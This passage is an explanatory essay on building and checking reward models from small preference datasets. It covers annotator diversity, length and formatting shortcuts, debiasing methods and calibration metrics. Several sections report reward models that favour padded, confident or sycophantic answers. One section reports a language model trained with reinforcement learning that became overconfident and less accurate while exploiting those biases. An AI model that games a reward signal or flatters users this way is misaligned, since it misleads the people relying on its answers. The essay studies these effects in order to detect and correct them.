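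The same happens in larger volunteer projects. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of AI-generated images that 294 AI enthusiasts rated through a Discord bot. The 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings, so the effective number of raters is at most 65. According to the dataset's documentation, the raters were mostly Western and their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

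Professional datasets can also have few annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 annotators labeled the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Only one person judged each prompt, and the public files do not show who gave which label. A hobbyist who adds these comparisons therefore cannot tell where the annotators disagreed or select annotators with similar taste.

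### How much groups disagree

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tested how well a language model chosen by a small group suits other people. 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the responses. The researchers then simulated panels that each picked the model their members rated highest on average. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from samples roughly representative of the US or UK. Others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

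Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population poorly. In the US sample, panels of men picked models that suited the population less well than those picked by mixed panels of the same size. Panels of white people did at least as well as mixed panels for the population on average, but worse for people who were not white. The most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when people saw it beside three others, so a single score cannot match everyone's first choice, however well the builder samples the annotators.

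*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, including three from OpenAssistant. Each model scored the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but when the groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the order tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship.

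These reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, who are not the groups the OpenAssistant survey would suggest. Annotator demographics are therefore a poor guide to whose opinions a reward model will favour. Christian and colleagues found that the base model also contributes values. The method may explain part of the ranking too, because a reward model that gives all answers similar scores produces nearly equal probabilities, which match a divided group better than a united one. Elle found no evidence that describing a group in the prompt was enough to overcome these biases.

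Even strong reward models are more accurate for some cultures than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, each with one culturally suitable response and three unsuitable ones. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best reward model with a scalar head, from the Skywork series, averaged 73.0%, ranging from 67.6% in Arabic to 78.1% in German. Questions about values were the hardest. Language models wrote the unsuitable responses using references deliberately chosen from the wrong topic or culture, so some pairs may be easier to judge than real disagreements.

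These differences affect the language models trained with the scores. The same team used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, and CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation in cultural test results. Accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10%.

A dataset can also hide disagreement if its responses are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of people who tell a chatbot about a loss. Some want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If both responses in every pair are secular, the labels cannot show this difference, however varied the annotators are. The team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with responses from 21 language models. In English, the models' responses covered the values of only 41% of the people.

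Sampling the same model several times rarely solved this. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, even though the request did not mention traditional values. A group of friends could use such a prompt to create pairs that test whether they really agree.

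### A language model as the only annotator

If one language model labels every pair, the dataset has a single, very consistent annotator. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model rated the same 1,000 texts twice. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.99 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Llama and a GPT model agreed at 0.80, and the models agreed notably less with paid human raters. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) found a smaller difference when it repeated the labelling of news topics. GPT-4o agreed with itself at 0.93 and a human annotator at about 0.80.

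Even if a language model often agrees with itself, that is no evidence that people would make the same choices. Running the model again only produces more labels from the same annotator. Adding a second language model brings some variety, though less than a second person might, since the 21 models in the survey above all leaned towards the same values in English.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured how well a language model can stand in for particular people. They invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four chatbots and rank them. They then gave GPT-4o each person's profile and conversation transcripts and asked it to reproduce the ranking. It identified the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings, collected in the same session, agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o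 is now old, and a newer model might come closer.

Across the whole group, however, GPT-4o's judgements of the four chatbots had a correlation of 0.99 with people's. A language model may therefore represent average taste better than a randomly chosen person does. Four chatbots are too few to be sure of this, and GPT-4o reversed the order of the top two.

Labels can also misrepresent the average preference. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often preferred responses that did not use their personal details, but a language-model judge favoured personalised responses far more than they did. The judge predicted only 59.6% of their strong preferences, even though it could read the same details. A reward model trained on that judge's labels would probably learn to favour personalisation that many users dislike.

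### A model of one person's taste

These problems don't apply to a reward model that its owner trains for personal use. If Branwen wants a model to pick folk tunes that he will enjoy, other listeners' opinions don't matter, so the between-person term disappears from the formula. His 600 labels then give a standard error of √(0.25/600), or 0.020, and more labels from him would reduce it further.

Other people's labels can still help a model learn which features of a text matter. Barreto and colleagues trained a network to produce features shared across annotators, with separate weights for each annotator. To adapt the model to a new person, they froze the features and fitted only that person's weights. They tested this on 500 artificial users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties such as length or the number of adverbs. About 30 pairs from a new user were enough to adapt the model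 well, and with 10 it predicted around 70% of that user's choices.

The method worked only when the training data identified which annotator had given each label. When the team refitted the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained on everyone's pooled labels, 10 pairs brought no clear improvement. Most public reward models are also trained on pooled labels, so a hobbyist who retrains only the last layer of one may need far more pairs. Real people are also less consistent than the artificial users, and their tastes may not reduce to a short list of shared properties.

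With real people, the benefit of personal training has been small. Kirk and colleagues used DPO to train one language model on the pooled PRISM choices and another that also learned a short code for each person. When participants compared four first responses without knowing which model wrote each, they chose the personal model's response 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%. After full conversations, they rated the personal model only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Most of the improvement over the original language model came from training on the pooled choices.

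This suggests that people share many preferences about ordinary conversation, but it is weak evidence about a hobbyist's project. The median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons, and the original responses were limited to about 50 words. Someone who labels 1,000 pairs of poems provides much more information, and people probably differ more about poetry than about ordinary conversation.

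### When one person's judgements change

Even a personal reward model is trained on preferences that can change over time. Suppose an annotator prefers the more detailed response 70% of the time in January and 40% of the time in June. A dataset with equal numbers of pairs from both months shows a 55% preference for detail, which describes neither month. A random split puts pairs from both months in the test set, so held-out accuracy does not show that the model is out of date.

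People's choices can change within a few days. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few pairs this difference could be chance. If the changes were independent random errors, 68% agreement would imply a flip rate of 20% per judgment. The true rate of reversals may be lower, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time.

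Taste is unlikely to change much in three days, so much of this is probably ordinary inconsistency. Separating inconsistency from drift requires annotators to repeat the same comparisons at different intervals. If an annotator agrees with 80% of their choices from yesterday and 65% of those from six months ago, the 15-point drop suggests drift.

General opinions appear to last longer than individual choices. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Over those two years, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement, and 46.8% of participants edited theirs, mostly in small ways. A person can also keep a principle, such as wanting honest answers, but apply it differently to a particular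 pair of responses.

Showing annotators the same pair twice is a good test of their care because it does not depend on anyone else's taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares this method mathematically with checking labels against an expert's. Repetition detects careless work better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when people are almost evenly divided on the pairs. But because it compares annotators only with themselves, it cannot detect unusual taste.

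### When a personal score becomes a general one

A model of a few people's taste becomes a problem when someone publishes it as a measure of quality. The best-documented example is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images instead of text. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built it alone in 2022. It is a small network that takes image features from a pretrained model and predicts a rating from 1 to 10. According to Taylor and colleagues, Schuhmann chose the network by looking at its results, and combined three sets of ratings in the way that suited "his subjective taste".

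| Source of ratings | Images | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of a photography competition site, about 210 ratings per image |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts, about 1.2 ratings per image |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts, about 1.5 ratings per image |

These choices would have been reasonable for sorting his own pictures. But LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion images from the web, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained its first versions on them. Other researchers adopted a score of 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image.

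Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more. Almost all were paintings, prints and photographs by Western or Japanese artists, and none came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, scored 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

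The audit shows a strong preference for realistic pictures, but it cannot show how much of that preference came from the raters. Most of the training images were photographs, which could produce the same preference no matter who rated them. Many of the museum's low-scoring images show objects such as pots and statues, and European sculpture and decorative arts also scored poorly. The largest set of ratings came from a big photography community, so the predictor represents more than a handful of enthusiasts.

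Users of the predictor would have struggled to check any of this. LAION-Logos has one sentence of documentation, and Taylor and colleagues found it only through an unlisted video. In the video, Schuhmann invited others to try larger sets of ratings and newer networks. By January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

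## Length, formatting and keywords as shortcuts

A reward model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a spurious feature, which predicts the labels in the training data but isn't what people value. Length is the best-known example. *Patterning in Practice* reports that the longer response is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets.

### How a shortcut forms

Suppose the chosen response is longer in 350 of a hobbyist's 500 pairs. When training starts, the margins are close to zero, so every pair's gradient is multiplied by about 0.5. The 350 pairs push towards higher scores for long responses and the other 150 push the opposite way, leaving a net push equal to 200 pairs. A preference for correct arithmetic might show up in only 30 pairs, so even if all 30 push the same way, the network will learn about length much faster.

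If the network detects only which response is longer, its loss is lowest when it scores the longer one about 0.85 higher, which corresponds to a 70% probability that the longer one is preferred. This lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.61. At that margin the gradients from the two groups cancel, because the 350 pairs where the longer response was preferred have a multiplier of 0.3, the 150 where the shorter one was preferred have a multiplier of 0.7, and each group adds up to 105.

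The shortcut also slows other learning. If the chosen response is longer in 25 of the 30 arithmetic pairs, the multiplier for those 25 drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The total pull towards correct arithmetic falls from 15 to 11, although the arithmetic in those pairs is as informative as before.

### Keywords that predict the label by luck

Length is linked to choice in large datasets too, but a small dataset adds links that are pure coincidence. Suppose 1,000 words are unrelated to the annotator's choices, and each appears in only one of the two responses in 20 pairs. Each word has a 2.07% chance of being in the chosen response in at least 15 of its 20 pairs, the same as the chance of getting at least 15 heads in 20 coin tosses. About 21 of the 1,000 words will therefore appear to predict the chosen response, and about 21 others will appear to predict the rejected one.

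| Pairs that each word separates | Needed for 75% | Words out of 1,000 that reach it by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 145 |
| 20 | 15 | 21 |
| 40 | 30 | 1 |
| 80 | 60 | 0.004 |

With 20 pairs per word, words that seem favoured only by chance can easily outnumber those the annotator really favours. A word the annotator truly favours 60% of the time has only about a one-in-eight chance of being favoured in at least 15 of 20 pairs. Quadrupling the dataset to 80 pairs per word practically eliminates the words that seem favoured only by chance.

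With 500 pairs and 1,000 distinct words, a model that gives each word its own weight has more weights than labels, so it can usually fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

Testing a reward model on held-out pairs shows whether it has learned keywords that matched the annotator's preferences only by chance, because the same coincidence is unlikely to occur twice. A length shortcut will go undetected if the annotator also favoured longer responses in the held-out pairs.

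### What pretraining changes

A pretrained network represents words with similar meanings in similar ways, rather than treating each word as an unrelated feature. It also already has features for more useful properties, such as whether a response answers the question. This is why Kaufmann and colleagues could reach 71% accuracy with 580 pairs. But pretrained networks also represent length and layout. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) looked for single neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words copied from the prompt, and found them mostly in the early layers of two reward models.

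*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model that has pretrained features with one that does not. Both learned to judge recordings of a video game character running to one of three launch pads. A rule supplied the labels by ranking runs that reached the preferred pad first, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none, with shorter runs ranked higher within each group. One model received the video through a frozen network pretrained on human play, and the other through a frozen layer of random weights.

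With pretrained features, accuracy reached about 90% after 100 comparisons, which takes only about 15 recordings if each is compared with all the others. With random features, results varied widely between runs. Accuracy generally rose with more comparisons when the left pad was preferred, but fell to about 20% when the right pad was preferred.

Jelley and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have learned to prefer short runs from one particular starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right pad began. They did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete. The training and test recordings came from the same game agent, so a shortcut that predicted the training labels should have predicted most of the test labels too. But the model's accuracy was 20%, meaning it put four out of five pairs in the wrong order. The result is still a reason for caution with small datasets,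 because even the largest training set, with about 500,000 comparisons, used only 1,000 recordings. Comparing the same recordings in more combinations did not make up for poor features.

### Where reward models and people disagree

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how five features affect reward models: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or flattering them) and vagueness. It tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a Skywork dataset of about 80,000 pairs.

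For each feature, the team had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then rewrite each answer to add the feature. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as the smoothness of the wording, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. Three people voted on each pair. Most voters were paid participants, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical.

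The reward models preferred the padded response in 60% of the length pairs, compared with 34% for the majority of voters. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. Both the models and the voters chose the more structured response in almost 90% of pairs. The models preferred sycophantic responses slightly less often than the voters did. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of pairs, ranging from 12.6% for structure to more than half for jargon and vagueness.

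Some of this disagreement reflects uncertainty among the voters. The agreement rates in the paper imply that all three voters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. If each voter had tossed a coin, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. Three other voters might have produced a different majority on many of the length pairs, so a reward model cannot consistently agree with the majority on them.

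To look for the source of the biases, the team examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. Annotators chose the list-structured response 65.5% of the time when the other response was not a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In the rewritten pairs, however, responses with more of a feature tended to get slightly fewer human votes (an average correlation of −0.12) but more wins under a reward model (0.36). The models appear to have learned strong preferences from weak patterns in the data, though the study did not compare them with a reward model trained on balanced data.

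The team then tried to repair the models with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They fine-tuned the reward models separately for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary pairs.

| Feature | Counterexamples | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the disagreement |
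|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The models favored long responses less, but their judgments of which ones were better didn't match people's noticeably more often.

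The slight increases for structure and sycophancy could also be chance, but they have a plausible cause. In every counterexample, the rejected response has the feature, which teaches the model to penalise the feature even when people like it or don't mind it. The risk is probably greater for a hobbyist, because adding 500 counterexamples to a dataset of 500 pairs would make them half of the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from models already trained on 80,000 pairs.

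### When developers correct too far

Some recent reward models have the opposite length bias and favour shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length and a padded version of the right answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words, against 171 for the ordinary right answers and 184 for the wrong ones. A model that judges only correctness should score the padded and ordinary right answers above the wrong answer equally often.

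| Reward model | Ordinary right answer preferred | Padded right answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, built on Qwen | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, built on Llama | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Ai2 model, 8 billion, built on Llama | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model, the oldest of the five, could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long. Its 83.7% on padded answers came from length alone. The newer models could recognise right answers, but padding those answers made the models choose the wrong one more often. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the developers had curated to remove a preference for long responses. People dislike padding too, so a small penalty is reasonable, but it should not make a wrong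 answer score higher than a right one.

Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a right answer had an effect of similar size, lowering accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. Most of the models also scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hesitant wrong one in nearly every test. Even the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million pairs, had this shortcut, so a large dataset removes accidental keywords but not those that most annotators reward.

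### How to find a shortcut

The simplest check, which needs no model, is to count how often the chosen response is the longer one in the held-out pairs. If it is longer in 70% of pairs and the reward model's accuracy is 72%, that accuracy doesn't show that the model learned anything beyond length. If annotators mostly chose the shorter response, the baseline to beat is always picking the shorter one.

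A words-only classifier extends this check to keywords and punctuation. It is a logistic regression fitted to the differences in word counts between the two responses. Because it ignores word order, it cannot assess reasoning or calculations. If it predicts held-out choices nearly as well as the reward model, surface features may explain most of the reward model's accuracy. With only a few hundred pairs, the largest weights are weak evidence about individual words, since many of them will be large by chance.

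A high baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but the reward model may not use it. Splitting the held-out pairs by whether the baseline is right helps show whether it does. For example, the longer response might be the chosen one in 140 of 200 pairs, and the shorter one in the other 60. A reward model with 72% accuracy could be right on 130 of the 140 (93%) but only 14 of the 60 (23%). With 60 pairs, the second figure has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to reveal the problem.

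This split can miss a shortcut when the longer and shorter responses also differ clearly in quality. Shinoda and colleagues applied it to GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, using pairs from RewardBench. Accuracy was 89.9% when the chosen response was longer and 89.3% when it was shorter, which suggests no length bias. On RM-Bench, where the responses differ only subtly in content, the same model scored 86.7% when style favoured the right answer and 45.7% when it favoured the wrong one.

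RM-Bench tests reward models' sensitivity to style with versions of each response that differ mainly in style, from short plain text to detailed text with headings and bold type. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy condition, the wrong answer has it in the hard condition, and the styles match in the normal condition. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, an earlier model with 27 billion parameters, shows the effect of style most clearly in the scores that Liu and colleagues report.

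| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, built on Llama | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The normal score of 71.9 measures how well the 27-billion-parameter model detects errors when style gives no clue. Helpful style adds 17 points. Misleading style subtracts almost 30, which puts the model below the 50% expected from guessing. Its average of 67.6 doesn't show these differences. Good data alone did not remove the bias from the smaller of the two newer models. Both learned from the same 26 million curated pairs, but the smaller model's easy and hard scores still differ by more than 35 points.

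A hobbyist can run a similar test by removing the bold text and bullet points from responses. The words stay the same, so any change in score comes from formatting. Adding a sentence that repeats an earlier one tests for length. The hobbyist should then compare the change in score with the typical margin between the scores of two competing responses. If formatting adds 0.6 to a score and half of all margins are below 0.8, formatting can reverse many choices.

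*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, and a statistical test keeps those linked to a label. This stage corrects for the number of patterns tried and includes a second test on separate data. The system then edits each pattern out of real examples to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical stage. One classifier relied on nine of them and another on six. On film reviews, patterns also passed the statistical stage, but the classifiers relied on none of them.

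Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the statistical stage on RewardBench 2 and found surface patterns. But their search for the classifiers used 5,000 examples, and the method has much less power on a few hundred pairs. If a hobbyist tests 1,000 words, each appearing in only one response of 20 pairs, a strict correction for multiple tests accepts a word only if it is in the chosen response at least 19 times. A check based on edits does not have this limit, because the hobbyist can make as many edited responses as needed.

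### Balancing and reweighting the data

The most direct remedy is to remove the imbalance. If the longer response won in 350 pairs and the shorter one won in 150, a builder could discard 200 pairs from the first group. This leaves 300 pairs but throws away 40% of the labelling work. The builder could instead balance the groups by giving each pair in the smaller one 2.33 times the weight, which keeps about as much information as 420 equally weighted pairs. But a mislabelled pair in that group then does 2.33 times as much damage, which matters if an impatient annotator rejected good long responses.

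Even if the chosen response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the differences in length may not cancel out. It might be 300 words longer in the first half and only 20 words shorter in the second, so a score that rises with each extra word would still fit the data. It is easier to prevent the problem by having the language model write two responses of similar length for most prompts. The labels then contain little information about length, and the reward model keeps whatever length preference it has from pretraining.

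*Patterning in Practice* reweights training pairs in a more elaborate way. It estimates how each pair affects the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench, then gives more weight to pairs that should improve the hard score. In a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the Skywork pairs, the hard score rose by 14.2 points, the easy score fell by 14.0, and the average barely changed. The score on RewardBench 2, which is a fairer test of general quality because the method used RM-Bench to set the weights, fell by 1.4 points. A version with separate targets for each subject raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

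A builder can also add ties by lengthening a response without improving it and training the model to give each version a 50% probability of being preferred. The loss on such a pair is lowest at a margin of zero, so unlike a counterexample, a tie does not train the model to penalise length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) refines this idea by choosing the ties that should most reduce reliance on spurious features. A tie is still the wrong label if the annotator dislikes padding, so the builder needs to know the annotator's view before adding many.

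### Correcting the score after training

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character or word. It is easy to add to a finished model, but the right size depends on the model, because scores have no fixed scale. At 0.001 per character, an extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by one point, which is enough to reverse a margin of 0.8 but hardly affects a margin of 8.

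Shinoda and colleagues compared this penalty with two other corrections. One, locally weighted regression, estimates how the score changes with length and subtracts that effect. The other, their own method, replaces the activity of neurons linked to the five style features with a typical value. The table gives RM-Bench results for FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
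|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Locally weighted regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neuron edits | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The regression reversed the bias. FsfairX now scored 20 points higher when the wrong answer had the elaborate style than when the right one did. A builder who looked only at the average would have missed this. The neuron edits avoided this trade-off, mainly because they changed very little. On GRM, they raised the hard score by about 2 points and lowered the easy score by half a point.

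Fein and colleagues work with the internal state h that the scalar head turns into a score. They average h over padded answers and over ordinary ones, and the difference gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. Before scoring a response, they remove the part of its state that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The method needs no retraining or human labels. It raised the Ai2 model's accuracy on padded right answers from 56.2% to 75.5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones, but the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. In best-of-N selection with 64 candidates per prompt, the method improved a length-adjusted measure of quality for four of the five reward models.

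The DeBERTa model's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. The correction worked, but the model had no way other than length to recognise a right answer. A hobbyist's model could fail in the same way if length is all it has learned, and then only better data will help.

When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models agreed in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing one direction could not reduce this sycophancy without also making the models less willing to agree with users who were right, or causing some other loss.

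### When one bias replaces another

Spurious features often occur together, so suppressing one can make a language model exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a 3-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning on scores from a strong Skywork reward model. They trained it with and without a length penalty and repeated each setting four times.

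| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in words or word fragments | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the language model became more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a builder who tested only those would have missed the drop. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, which shows that the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt make responses longer and reward models already give them lower scores, so leaving them out both reduces the penalty and raises the reward model's score.

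Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the team found no clear increase in the training experiment.

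Tests on a fixed set of pairs cannot rule out that correcting one bias has introduced another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model, with identical test results, can lead to opposite outcomes depending on which language model is trained with it. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. They propose examining the text that results from using the corrected score for best-of-N selection or training, and measuring its confidence and sycophancy as well as its length.

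Measuring length bias across all responses can be misleading. When the team applied locally weighted regression to five reward models, the average correlation between length and score across all responses fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so a builder should measure the effect of length within each prompt.

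### When length is part of quality

A good objection to all these remedies is that longer responses are often better. Three workable steps for removing candle wax take more words than one bad suggestion, and a model that ignored everything related to length would lose useful information. The studies above partly support this objection. In ordinary datasets the longer response wins more than half the time, but the voters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study rejected the padded version in about two-thirds of pairs. People seem to value what the extra words usually contain, so length predicts their choices only when longer responses contain more of it.

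Whether a length penalty helps depends on whether longer responses are actually better. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label responses, then trained a language model on the results with DPO. Adding the length penalty to GRM reduced the language model's average response from 2,193 characters to 1,571. Its win rate against a stronger model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. After a statistical adjustment for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses, the win rate instead rose from 37.5% to 44.5%.

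The annotator of a personal dataset can test whether they prefer shorter responses. They could take 30 of their chosen responses, have a language model shorten them without removing any information, and compare the two versions of each without knowing which is which. Someone with no preference would have less than a 1% chance of choosing the shorter version 22 or more times. If the annotator does prefer brevity, a reward model that favors shorter responses is working correctly rather than relying on a spurious feature.

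If the annotator cares about content instead, the most useful new pairs are those in which the shorter response is clearly better. In the example of 500 pairs, a model that has learned the length shortcut gives such a pair a multiplier of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for a pair in which the longer response wins. Each pair won by the shorter response therefore does more than twice as much to correct the model. Adding these pairs also avoids discarding data or penalising long responses that deserve to win.

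## When the reward model's confidence is wrong

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model scores the annotator's preferred response higher, but ignores the size of the margin. The margin matters when deciding which of the model's choices to trust. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. A model is well calibrated if such probabilities match how often it is right, so annotators will have chosen the higher-scoring response in about 95% of the pairs where the model predicts 95%. Researchers have mostly measured calibration on models trained on tens of thousands of pairs or more, so claims about calibration with smaller datasets rest largely on how the training loss works.

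### Two measures of calibration

Suppose a hobbyist tests a reward model on 100 held-out pairs. The model's confidence on a pair is the probability it gives to the response it scores higher, which is never below 50%. The hobbyist groups the pairs by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its pairs the model got right.

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
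|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 60–70% | 20 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 70–80% | 20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 80–90% | 20 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 90–100% | 30 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each group:

ECE = (10 × 0.05 + 20 × 0 + 20 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.08

The Brier score, which can be calculated without grouping the pairs, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, which is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right choice at 95% confidence adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum being averaged, and a wrong one adds 0.95², or about 0.90. The Brier score for these 100 pairs is about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a model that always gives 50%.

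Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every case the same average probability, while the Brier score usually stays above zero even when calibration is perfect. The Brier score also mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence has a Brier score of 0.188. An overconfident model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 95% confidence does slightly better, at 0.183, despite an ECE of 0.15.

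### Why the test must hide the winner

Because preference files usually list the chosen response first, software might mistakenly use the probability that the chosen response wins as the model's confidence, then check whether the model was right. Shen and colleagues note that the model is right by definition whenever this probability is above 50%. Every group above 50% then has an accuracy of 100%, and every group below has 0%. For the 100 pairs above, the faulty calculation gives an ECE of 0.21, which is one minus the average confidence of 0.79. The number of mistakes doesn't affect the ECE, so a model could improve its score by becoming more confident.

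One remedy is to use the higher of the two probabilities, as in the table. Shen and colleagues prefer to enter each pair twice, once in each order, labeled 1 if the chosen response is first and 0 if it is second. Both methods give the same ECE, but entering pairs twice covers probabilities from 0 to 1 on a reliability diagram, which plots how often an outcome happens against its predicted probability. The diagrams in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) cover only half that range because the preferred item always comes second. Entering pairs twice adds no information, so the sampling error is still that of 100 pairs.

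### How repeated training inflates the margins

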